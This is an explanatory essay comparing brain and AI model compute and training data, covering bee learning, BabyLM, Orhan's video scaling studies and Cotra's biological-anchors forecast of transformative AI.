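The bee is one of the few animals whose learning researchers have compared in detail with an AI model's. Ajeya Cotra suggested in her 2020 forecast that computer vision models were about as capable as bees while using a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked this on few-shot classification, the task of sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each.

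For the bees, Shor used a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and chose among four others. It got sugar water if it landed on the matching picture. During about three days of training, the bees had to find an exact match. The researchers then tested whether they could choose a different picture from the same category, such as another landscape or another star-shaped flower. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They probably saw each picture at a resolution of only about 20 × 20 pixels.

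For the model, Shor chose a 2019 network that classified 32 × 32 pixel pictures with one example per category. It was right 72.8% of the time when choosing among five categories. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five categories, so even this network, the least accurate on the list she consulted, did better.

The compute estimate for the bee uses the middle of Carlsmith's ranges for a neuron and a synapse:

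1e9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3e9 FLOP/s

1e6 neurons × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e10 FLOP/s

Shor assumed that about a third of the total, or 4e9 FLOP/s, was relevant to the task, because the parts of the bee's brain most responsible for visual processing and learning contain about a third of its neurons. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses

4e9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2e10 FLOP per picture

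The network uses about 2e7 FLOP per picture, a thousandth of the bee's figure. Both figures are rough. Shor calls the five seconds for the bee's decision somewhat arbitrary, and a bee that decided in half a second would use only 100 times as much compute as the network. The network's figure comes from scaling down a different network's compute by depth and picture size, so it would be too low if the smaller network has wider layers than the other one.

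The comparison favours the network in several other ways. Its developers built it for this one task, while the bee uses the same brain to fly, navigate and find food. The bees trained only on exact matches and worked out the categories without being taught them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on the LessWrong version of Shor's post, *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, that a bee might recognise the right picture and still land on another because it wants to do something else.

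Bees may also depend on movement more than a test with pictures on a wall allows. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a digital model of a bee's brain, built by researchers there, in which movement during flight produces clearer signals. The model could learn complex patterns with very few neurons.

Shor concluded that a model able to transform the economy might need a thousand times less compute to run than the human brain, but advised readers not to rely much on this estimate. Shah reduced the factor to about 20, which he called a rough guess. He expected such a model to need much broader abilities than an image classifier, though not everything a human can do.

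Another commenter pointed out that the comparison leaves out training, which usually accounts for most of a model's computation. Cannell's claim is about training, so a thousandfold gap in compute at run time doesn't contradict it. The gap does suggest that a specialised network can do one part of an animal's job with very little computation, so comparing such a network with a whole animal is misleading.

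### Is a Minecraft program as clever as a cat?

VPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned to play the video game Minecraft by imitating recordings of human players and then practising for rewards. It can craft diamond tools, which takes a long series of steps. Cannell put its intelligence between a cat's and a raven's. By his figures, it used 25 times as much compute as a cat and 2.5 times as much as a raven, so it should have ranked slightly above the raven. He attributed the shortfall partly to its simpler design. The difference is also well within the error of such estimates.

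Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans. Shah, who helped run a competition for Minecraft programs, called this wildly false, and Cannell withdrew the claim. Shah also rated VPT well below a cat. He thought it might have memorised the most common strategies of human players rather than learned to plan.

Cannell replied by imagining a game that simulated a cat's life, in which a program like VPT could learn from video recorded by cameras on real cats. He expected the program to do well, because cats mostly chase and ambush things and aren't especially good at puzzles. Shah answered that most simulations are much less varied than the real world. If the game were as varied as reality, he didn't think VPT's methods and budget would be enough to match a cat. Cannell countered that many house cats see little more than the inside of one house.

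Another commenter pointed out that a patient owner can teach a cat to respond to commands and do tricks, and that it was unclear what it would mean for VPT to learn these. Cannell thought it equally unlikely that anyone could train a cat to make diamond tools in Minecraft, even with its brain connected directly to the game.

Nobody has given a cat and a program the same tasks, and the two sides disagree about which abilities should count. Shah's objection is stronger if intelligence means coping with new situations, an ability VPT had little chance to demonstrate. Until someone runs such a test, VPT's position in the table rests on opinion about what cats can do and can't serve as evidence for the formula.

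### Language

Cannell's comparison seems to hold up better for language. He assigned the brain's language areas about 10% of the human total, or 1e24 operations. Training GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP. The model produced fluent text, but it often got facts wrong and lost track of long arguments. Cannell argued that memory and reasoning depend on other parts of the brain, so a model of the language areas alone should have the same weaknesses.

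Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compared storage instead. He estimated that the brain's two main language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, contain 400 to 700 million neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, that would be 400 to 700 billion synapses. Google's PaLM, the largest language model he considered, had 540 billion parameters. He thought the language ability of such models was already within a factor of ten of people's.

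His inputs point to a slightly higher number. He took the two areas to be about 6% of the cortex, which has about 16 billion neurons:

16e9 neurons × 6% × 1,000 synapses ≈ 1e12 synapses

The total would be about 4e12 synapses at the monkey average of 3,950 per neuron. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about which parts of the brain to include, because understanding a sentence also takes memory and knowledge of the world.

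Millidge's method gives a very different result for hearing and vision. He estimated that hearing uses 700 billion to 1 trillion synapses, but OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech nearly as well as people, has about 1.2 billion parameters, roughly 600 to 800 times fewer. He estimated 3 to 5 trillion synapses for vision, while the image generator Stable Diffusion had only about 900 million parameters. He suggested that artificial networks might be more efficient than the brain, or that the brain solves a much harder problem, such as interpreting continuous video. The BabyVision results support the second explanation. Hearing also involves more than transcribing speech, since people locate sounds and follow one voice in a noisy room.

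In later models, training compute seems to be a better guide to ability than storage. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than PaLM but used about 15 times as much training compute, and it is more capable. Cannell's formula fits this result better than a count of synapses and parameters does, though better training data and methods also contributed to the improvement.

### Models that have passed the human total

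By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4's training compute was about twice Cannell's human figure of 1e25, and Grok 4's was 50 times that figure. If ability were proportional to P, Grok 4 would be far ahead of people at almost everything.

The best recent models outperform most people in some areas. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures from 30 subjects. Few people could do that without years of study. But on the part of BabyVision that tests the ability to spot small visual differences and similarities, adults scored 92.3%, Gemini 46.2% and Grok 4 11.0%. On questions about which item differs from the rest, adults got 87.5% right and Grok 4 got none.

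This result may still fit the formula. Grok 4 trained mainly on text, and the 1e24 operations that Cannell's method gives for human vision are 0.2% of its total training compute. If Grok 4 used less than that to learn from images, it had less visual training than a person, and the formula would predict its poor visual skills. But in that case the model's total compute is useless for predicting any particular skill, and a forecaster needs to know what the compute was used for.

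Cannell didn't expect larger versions of existing models to match people automatically. He thought that new algorithms might be necessary, and that compute mainly limits what is possible. This weaker claim implies that a model with much less compute than a brain is unlikely to match the brain's general ability, and that a model with several orders of magnitude more compute than a brain is unlikely to be limited by compute. No model has clearly contradicted the first part, because those that matched people with less compute did so on narrow tasks.

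Whether the second half is in doubt depends on whether the estimate includes the factor of 100 for sparse activity. If it does, Grok 4's training used less than 100 times the compute of a human lifetime, and its weaknesses are compatible with Cannell's view. Without that factor, the human total is 1e23 and Grok 4 used 5,000 times as much, so what models still can't do must be due to their data, their design, or what people inherit from evolution.

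## How much experience do brains and models learn from?

A child has heard about 50 million words by the age of five, while a large language model trains on trillions. Training compute hides this difference. Under the 6ND rule, it grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so two learners can have the same total and very different experience. Here are two invented language models:

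| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, little text | 1e12 | 1e8 | 6e20 FLOP | 0.0001 |
| Small model, much text | 1e8 | 1e12 | 6e20 FLOP | 10,000 |

The brain is more like the large model. It has at least 1e14 synapses and about 1e9 seconds to learn, or at least 100,000 synapses per second of experience, whereas Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. A network with far more parameters than examples tends to memorise its data instead of finding patterns that apply elsewhere, but people learn well even with so many more synapses than seconds of experience.

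### Words

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the number of words a child has heard by age five at 50 million, or about 10 million a year. According to several studies, children of that age process grammar much as adults do. Someone who keeps hearing 10 million words a year, and from age six also reads for an hour a day at 240 words a minute, takes in roughly 430 million words by age 30.

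Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words at the usual 0.75 words per token. That is over 200,000 times as many as the five-year-old heard and about 27,000 times as many as the 30-year-old heard or read. Some later models used more text, including Qwen3, for which Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. Individual people score about 0.9. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best BabyLM model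 reached 0.81 with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but every entry scored below people on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. The organisers also found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn tasks from examples in the prompt. Earlier research found that the circuits for this kind of learning form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, several times what the 30-year-old above has heard and read.

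The models do worse on the rare constructions that linguists cite to argue that children must have innate knowledge of grammar. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, scored 0.65 on a test of these constructions after training on 10 million words, and barely beat chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor proved the argument for innate grammar. Wilcox (2025) concludes more positively from the first round that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-scale amount of text, but not yet in a way that is plausible for people.

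The models in these experiments train on about as many words as a child encounters, but the text is often unlike what children hear. The winner of the second round, GPT-BERT, took only about 10% of its training text from speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text generated by another language model, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from that model's much larger training set. But the source of the text seems to matter little for BLiMP. GPT-2 scored the same after training on 4.3 million words of conversations with children as it did after training on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. It could also mean that BLiMP covers basic grammar that appears in almost any text.

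BabyLM models also use far less compute than a child's brain. For the third round, the organisers trained a version of GPT-BERT with about 120 million parameters, in 12,330 steps of 131,072 tokens:

6 × 1.2e8 × 12,330 × 131,072 ≈ 1.2e18 FLOP

At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 1.6e23 FLOP in five years.

| Learner | Different words of text or speech | Compute | FLOP per word |
|---|---|---|---|
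| GPT-BERT | 1e8 | 1.2e18 FLOP | 1.2e10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.2e13 | 3.8e25 FLOP | 3e12 |
| Child to age five | 5e7 | 1.6e23 FLOP | 3e15 |

The child's total includes everything else the brain does, such as seeing and walking. But even if language took only a tenth of it, the child would use about 100 times as much compute per word as Llama's training did. A BabyLM model's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn from a child's input.

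Adding compute to current designs may not be enough, though. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that BabyLM's rules limit the number of words and allow at most ten passes through the text, but don't limit FLOP, so entrants can use as much computation per word as they like. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between an entry's compute and its score in the two text-only tracks. A fourth round is part of the EMNLP 2026 conference, and BabyLM has added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

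### Years of video

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) estimated how much everyday video a network would need to recognise objects as well as a person. He collected 1,301 hours (54 days) of video. Half was feature films, about 500 hours came from cameras on the heads of three young children, and the rest came from head cameras on adults.

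He used two self-supervised methods, which learn from the video without labels. In one, he cut the video into episodes of just under five minutes and trained a network to tell which episode a frame came from. In the other, DINO, he trained a network to produce the same output for two altered versions of a frame.

Each network then trained on 13 labelled photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, about 1% of the usual training set. Two people in an earlier experiment had received the same number per category. Orhan set human-level accuracy at 90%, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the top five guesses. The networks reached 42.6% with the episode method and 43.7% with DINO.

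To extrapolate, he repeated the training with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the video and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of hours. With the episode method, accuracy rose by roughly 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. The remaining 47 points would take nearly seven such increases:

1,301 hours × 10^6.8 ≈ 8e9 hours, or about 900,000 years

With DINO, accuracy rose by under 5 points per tenfold increase, which gives 1.4 billion years. The estimates also depend heavily on the number of labels:

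| Labelled photographs | Episode method | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% of ImageNet | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
| 2% of ImageNet | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of ImageNet, training only a final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

Doubling the number of labels made the estimates over 100 times smaller. This matters because the people in the experiment had surely heard the names of many of the objects before, whereas the networks had only the labels they were given. The last row gives the networks too many labels, since nobody learns from over a million labelled photographs. The study gives good evidence that these networks learned slowly from everyday video, but the estimated number of years means very little.

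In 2023, Orhan varied the size of the network and the sharpness of the picture as well as the amount of video. He had 4,971 hours this time, mostly from Ego4D, a collection of head-camera recordings by 923 people. He trained 78 networks with 22 million to 633 million parameters, on pictures 224 to 476 pixels wide. The method hid 80% of each picture and trained the network to fill in the rest. He then fitted the formula

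accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

where n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters, r the number of pixels, and the other letters are constants. Because the three terms multiply, a larger network or a sharper picture increases the benefit of more video.

| | Video | Parameters | Picture width | Accuracy with 1% of labels | Accuracy with 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
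| Largest network trained | 5,000 hours | 0.6 billion | 476 pixels | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Projection, each factor doubled | 10,000 hours | 1.3 billion | 672 pixels | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Projection, each factor quadrupled | 20,000 hours | 2.5 billion | 952 pixels | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The claim that human-level recognition needs only 20,000 hours of video, about what a five-year-old has seen while awake, comes from the last row. The projection in that row passes 90% only with 2% of the labels, and falls short of it with the number of labels that the people in the experiment received.

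The new estimate is so much lower because Orhan used larger networks and sharper pictures. The results from his smallest network and smallest pictures alone still implied 1 million to 100 million years, in line with the earlier study.

There is little evidence for the effect of sharpness, although quadrupling each factor looks like a modest step. He tried three widths, but two of them, 448 and 476 pixels, are nearly the same, and he used those two only with the largest network. The formula also doesn't cap accuracy at 100%. With 2% of the labels, the second doubling adds 10.5 points, and another gain of that size would bring accuracy to 104%.

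Orhan also projected results for distorted pictures, on which people average 72.3%. With 25 times as much of everything, including 14 years of video, the projection reaches 70.6% with the extra labels, a score he counts as human level, but only 45.0% without them.

A direct test would train a network of the projected size on 20,000 hours of video. Two studies from 2026 used recordings from children, but they had under 900 hours and used different tests, so they neither confirm nor refute the projection.

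### Recordings from children's heads

Both studies used BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by more than 30 young children. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours of this video and its accompanying speech. They then tested whether the models could match pictures to words and sentences that used vocabulary from the recordings. A model similar to CLIP and one that generates text both scored close to chance. The same designs, trained on a similar amount of captioned-picture data, came close to an ordinary CLIP trained on web data.

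The main difference was how well the words matched the pictures. Lin and colleagues used an existing model to score how well each utterance fitted what the camera showed at that moment, then shuffled the utterances and scored them again. The result is 0 if shuffling makes no difference and 1 if the real pairs are completely distinct from the shuffled ones. Captions scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the children's recordings 0.012. A parent who says "we'll see grandma tomorrow" while the child looks at a spoon gives the child very little help in learning either "grandma" or "spoon".

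This score probably understates what children can use. The scoring model was trained on web pictures and may miss matches in blurry frames, and a head camera doesn't record exactly where the child is looking. An earlier model trained on 61 hours of recordings from one child learned to connect some words with objects, though researchers have questioned how robust that learning was.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) had much more success with nearly the same recordings in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, because they tested a model on motion, depth and objects, which requires no words. Their model, BabyZWM, receives one whole frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and learns to fill in the missing 90%. To do this well, it has to learn how things move.

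The researchers could then find an object by shifting one small patch of a picture and checking which other parts the trained model predicted would move with it. BabyZWM was about as good at this as some networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures, though slightly worse than the best one. Given two views of a scene, as from two eyes, it correctly identified the farther of two points over 90% of the time.

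Aw and colleagues trained their model on 868 hours of video, which they estimate equals about three months of waking life. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most of the tasks. They used other networks as a stand-in for human performance instead of comparing the model with children directly. The result therefore shows that a network can learn a lot about motion and depth from video of what a child sees, but not that it learns as much as the child does.

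### Does a child see more data than a language model reads?

Counting bits might seem a way to compare all this experience on one scale. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data than the largest language models. He assumed 16,000 waking hours and 10 bytes per second for each of the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2e6 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1e15 bytes

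A language model trained on 1e13 tokens of two bytes each gets 2e13 bytes, 50 times less. In later talks, LeCun used one byte per fibre and a larger body of text, which put both at roughly 1e14 bytes.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the reader can largely predict it from those before it. They put the flow of information into the senses at around a billion bits per second. If a child learned at the rate of behaviour, the same 16,000 hours would provide

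5.8e7 seconds × 10 bits ≈ 5.8e8 bits, or about 7e7 bytes

| Rate used for the child | Child to age four | Language model's text | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's optic nerve estimate | 1e15 bytes | 2e13 bytes | Child, by 50 times |
| Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second | 7e7 bytes | 2e13 bytes | Model, by about 280,000 times |

LeCun's calculation counts the signals that reach the brain, most of which repeat what the eye sent a moment before. Zheng and Meister's figure measures choices in behaviour rather than learning. A child who sits still and watches a ball roll may learn something, so 10 bits per second is probably too low as a rate of learning. The figure for text, two bytes per token, counts raw storage, so comparing it with LeCun's figure would be fairer than comparing it with Zheng and Meister's.

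Even a correct count of bits wouldn't measure how useful the data is for a particular skill. BabyZWM learned about motion from the small differences between nearly identical frames, but other models learned almost nothing about words from the same kind of video. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, still learned to read and write, so language can't depend on years of normal visual input.

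### Why do people need so little data?

One possible reason is that children choose much of their experience, for example by picking up a toy, turning it over and asking what it is. In a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other kitten along in a small basket. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the ones that walked learned to avoid the deep side of a visual cliff. A network trained on a child's recordings is like the kitten in the basket, because its input depends on someone else's choices.

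Attempts to give language models a more active role have had mixed results. In BabyLM's third round, models that could write text and learn from a larger model's feedback generally scored lower than models trained on text alone. But the model that won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track trained most on the words it predicted worst. Active choice remains a plausible explanation, but there is little evidence yet of how much data it saves.

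The innate structure that evolution provides could also reduce how much a child has to learn. This would help explain why children learn to talk in very different conditions, including Tsimane children in Bolivia, who hear very little speech addressed to them. Aw and colleagues distinguish innate content, such as a built-in concept of an object, from innate learning machinery. BabyZWM started without any such concepts, so its success weakens the case for innate content in early vision. Models' failures on rare constructions leave the question open for grammar.

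Of these explanations, the number of synapses bears most directly on compute. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger language models need fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy, and Orhan's 2023 results suggest the same pattern for vision. The human visual system has about 30,000 times more synapses (using the central estimate of 2e13) than his largest network had parameters. But larger networks can overfit small datasets, so matching the brain's ratio of synapses to data might not work with current training methods.

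The evidence for a better learning rule is the strongest, because researchers can change the rule and keep the data the same. BabyZWM answered nearly all the questions in a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand removes its support. V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta, did about as well after training on much more data, but did clearly worse when trained on BabyView. In language, a model that learned by filling in missing words scored 0.80 on BLiMP after training on 10 million words. GPT-2, which predicts the next word, scored 0.75 after training on 100 million. The first BabyLM round didn't limit how many times a model could train on the same text, so some of that advantage may come from extra compute.

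If the brain's advantage comes mostly from size, developers could make up for scarce data with more compute. Quadrupling the video, parameters and pixels in Orhan's projection would take at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the compute of his largest run. If the advantage instead comes mostly from the learning rule, a developer could match the brain's lifetime compute and still need far more data than a person does.

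## How is a brain estimate turned into a forecast date?

A forecaster can turn a compute estimate into a date with three numbers. These are the threshold T, which is the compute that a sufficiently capable AI would need, the compute C of today's largest training run, and the factor g by which the largest run grows each year. The forecast is then

years = log(T ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

Grok 4, for example, used 5e26 FLOP in 2025. If the threshold were 1e30 FLOP and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the wait would be

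log(1e30 ÷ 5e26) ÷ log(5) ≈ 4.7 years

so a run of that size would arrive in 2030. The estimate of the brain affects only T, but forecasters have derived very different thresholds from it.

### Thresholds for running a brain-sized program

Moravec and Kurzweil expressed T as a speed. They asked when a computer at a certain price would perform as many operations per second as a brain, so C was the speed of computers already sold at that price.

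In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 1e13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by about 2030. Ten years later he had raised his estimate to 1e14 instructions per second and expected cheap machines to get there in the 2020s. The formula gives a similar date if a cheap computer in 1998 carried out about 1e9 instructions per second and speeds doubled every 18 months:

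log(1e14 ÷ 1e9) ÷ log(2^(1/1.5)) ≈ 25 years

Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 200 times higher:

1e11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2e16 calculations per second

He still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020, because he thought the growth in computing speed would accelerate. Meeting that date from the same 1e9 requires 24 doublings in 21 years. His estimate assumes 200 spikes per second, a rate that Lennie's energy budget rules out. If he had assumed one spike per second, the same growth would have reached the threshold about seven years earlier.

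Neither forecast includes the compute needed to find the right program. Kurzweil instead allowed time for finding it, and predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to convince people in conversation that it is human. He expected scientists to learn much of the program's design by scanning brains.

If a brain-sized program needs 1e9 seconds of experience and the developer wants to finish training it in 100 days, the computer has to be about 116 times as fast as the brain. If the program learns less efficiently than a person, the computer has to be faster still.

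### Cotra's thresholds for training

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known forecast that uses a training threshold. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods available in 2020. In one of her descriptions, such a system could raise the growth rate of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%.

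She considered six hypotheses about the compute required, each based on a quantity from biology that she calls an anchor, and gave each a probability:

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like size, seconds to minutes per attempt | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
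| Genome | Brain-like speed, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like size, minutes to days per attempt | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like size, weeks to years per attempt | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | No estimate | 10% |

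Some accounts of the report use different numbers. Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten gives the three neural-network thresholds as 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 FLOP, and many later discussions repeat these. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, assigns a weight of 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones, the reverse of Cotra's weights.

The three neural-network hypotheses have 65% of the weight between them. Cotra calculates their thresholds in four steps.

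1. **Speed.** Her central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s. She assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, because human designs may be less efficient than the brain's. A subjective second is the running time in which the model does what a person does in one second, such as reading about four words.

2. **Parameters.** Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second to be enough, based on how often synapses receive spikes, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. This gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP per second has about 3e14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses.

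3. **Attempts.** Larger networks need more training examples. From theory and experiments on existing networks, Cotra estimates that a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 attempts at its task. For 3e14 parameters, that is 6.5e14 attempts, or about two per parameter.

4. **Time per attempt.** She multiplies the number of attempts by the length of each one, which she calls the effective horizon length, H:

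Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × H × number of attempts

The middle of her short range is 32 seconds, so the central values give

1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

Her published median for short horizons is lower, at 1e31, because she combined full probability distributions instead of multiplying single values. Multiplying single values gives 2e35 for medium horizons, about seven times her median, and 2e38 for long horizons, about twice her median.

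Cotra also uses the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes one hour per attempt and a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per second:

1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this would have cost $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

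### Horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about a second. If a model plans a company's strategy and the only feedback is whether the company survives, its horizon may be years.

Cotra divides the possible horizon lengths into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000. Short horizons last from 1 to 1,000 seconds, medium ones up to 1e6 seconds (about 12 days), and long ones up to 1e9 seconds (about 32 years). She calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

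She thinks short horizons are enough for a lot of useful work. A model could learn to answer customer service calls by predicting what human staff say, because the right reply usually depends only on the last few sentences. Programs that suggested the next line of code already existed in 2020, and she expected similar methods to work for scheduling, research assistance and some factory work.

Cotra's argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft*, trained on 400,000 years of play, while professional players usually train for a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning method as efficient as a person's, so she expected them to train models to learn (meta-learning). Evolution improved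 animals' ability to learn by selecting among them over generations that lasted months or years. If meta-learning has to compare models in the same way, it may need to run each one for a similar length of time to find out which learns better.

But she lists several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for actions they expect to pay off later, as parents praise children for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into a long plan. Skills learned on short tasks may also work on longer ones, as when a model that has learned the rules of addition adds numbers longer than any it has practised on.

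Long-horizon skills may also be simple. Cotra imagines a robot that gets a reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. The difficult part is learning to control its limbs, and it gets feedback on each movement almost immediately. It also has to learn to go left rather than right, which takes 10,000 steps to test but involves very little learning. The average horizon could therefore be close to one step.

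A transformative model would need training at a mixture of short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the proportions, which nobody knows. In one of Cotra's examples, the possible horizons are 1 second, 10 seconds and so on up to 1e9 seconds. A fixed share of the training goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on, with whatever is left at the end going to the longest. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%.

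### The other three anchors

The lifetime hypothesis starts from the brain's lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason for multiplying is that existing models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Another reason is Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts, which found that human products cost roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. The comparison is relevant because Cotra considers training similar to manufacturing.

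Cotra's initial median for the lifetime hypothesis is 1e27 FLOP. She then lowers the probability of amounts of training compute that companies could already afford, since a company would probably have trained a transformative model if it cost only a few million dollars. AlphaStar used about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra rules out anything below 1e23 FLOP, leaves the probabilities above 1e27 unchanged, and reduces those in between. This removes about 30% of the hypothesis's probability and raises its median to 1e28 FLOP.

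The genome hypothesis assumes the model runs at 1e16 FLOP per second but has only 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Evolution selected among compact genomes that produce large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. The model would have to perform more than ten million FLOP per second for each parameter, compared with at most 1,000 in an ordinary network. Cotra doubts that researchers could design such a model quickly.

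Results in meta-learning also count against the genome hypothesis. A mouse's genome is about as large as ours, so by the same reasoning, training a small model to learn video games quickly would have cost only $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn such skills. Cotra still gives the hypothesis 10%, because the genome may indicate how much of a model's training needs long horizons.

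The evolution hypothesis uses the total of 1e41 FLOP unchanged, partly because Cotra thought the reasons for lowering and raising it might roughly cancel out.

She treats the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default and estimates an 80% chance that its threshold or a lower one would be enough. She gives medium horizons the most weight because she expects the shortcuts above to reduce a horizon of months to one of hours or days.

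### From thresholds to a date

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon threshold would have cost $3e17 in 2020. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of the report, puts the cost of such training at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra's forecast therefore depends on three trends that make the training affordable:

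- **Hardware.** The amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. After that, spending doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of US economic output.
- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis.

A simplified version of her calculation shows how these work together. By 2025, hardware has doubled twice and a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4e26. If algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the medium-horizon threshold has fallen from 3e34 to 7.5e33. From then on, hardware contributes 0.4 doublings a year, spending 0.5 and algorithms 0.4, for a total of 1.3. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5 a year:

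log(7.5e33 ÷ 4e26) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 18 years

The training would become affordable in about 2043. Cotra's full model gives later dates partly because its trends slow as they approach their limits. In this example, spending would reach about half a trillion dollars by 2043, which is near her limit for spending.

Her model repeats the comparison for every year and every threshold. The probability of TAI by a given year is the weighted share of thresholds affordable by then. She assumes that if none of the six hypotheses is right, TAI won't arrive this century. Her forecast is for when someone can afford the training, and building the model could take longer.

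Karnofsky reports the results as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives the 2020 results as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In that 2022 update, she raised the probability for 2036 to 35%, moved her median to about 2040, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI in mind than before. She also thought meta-learning might be unnecessary, which made short horizons more plausible.

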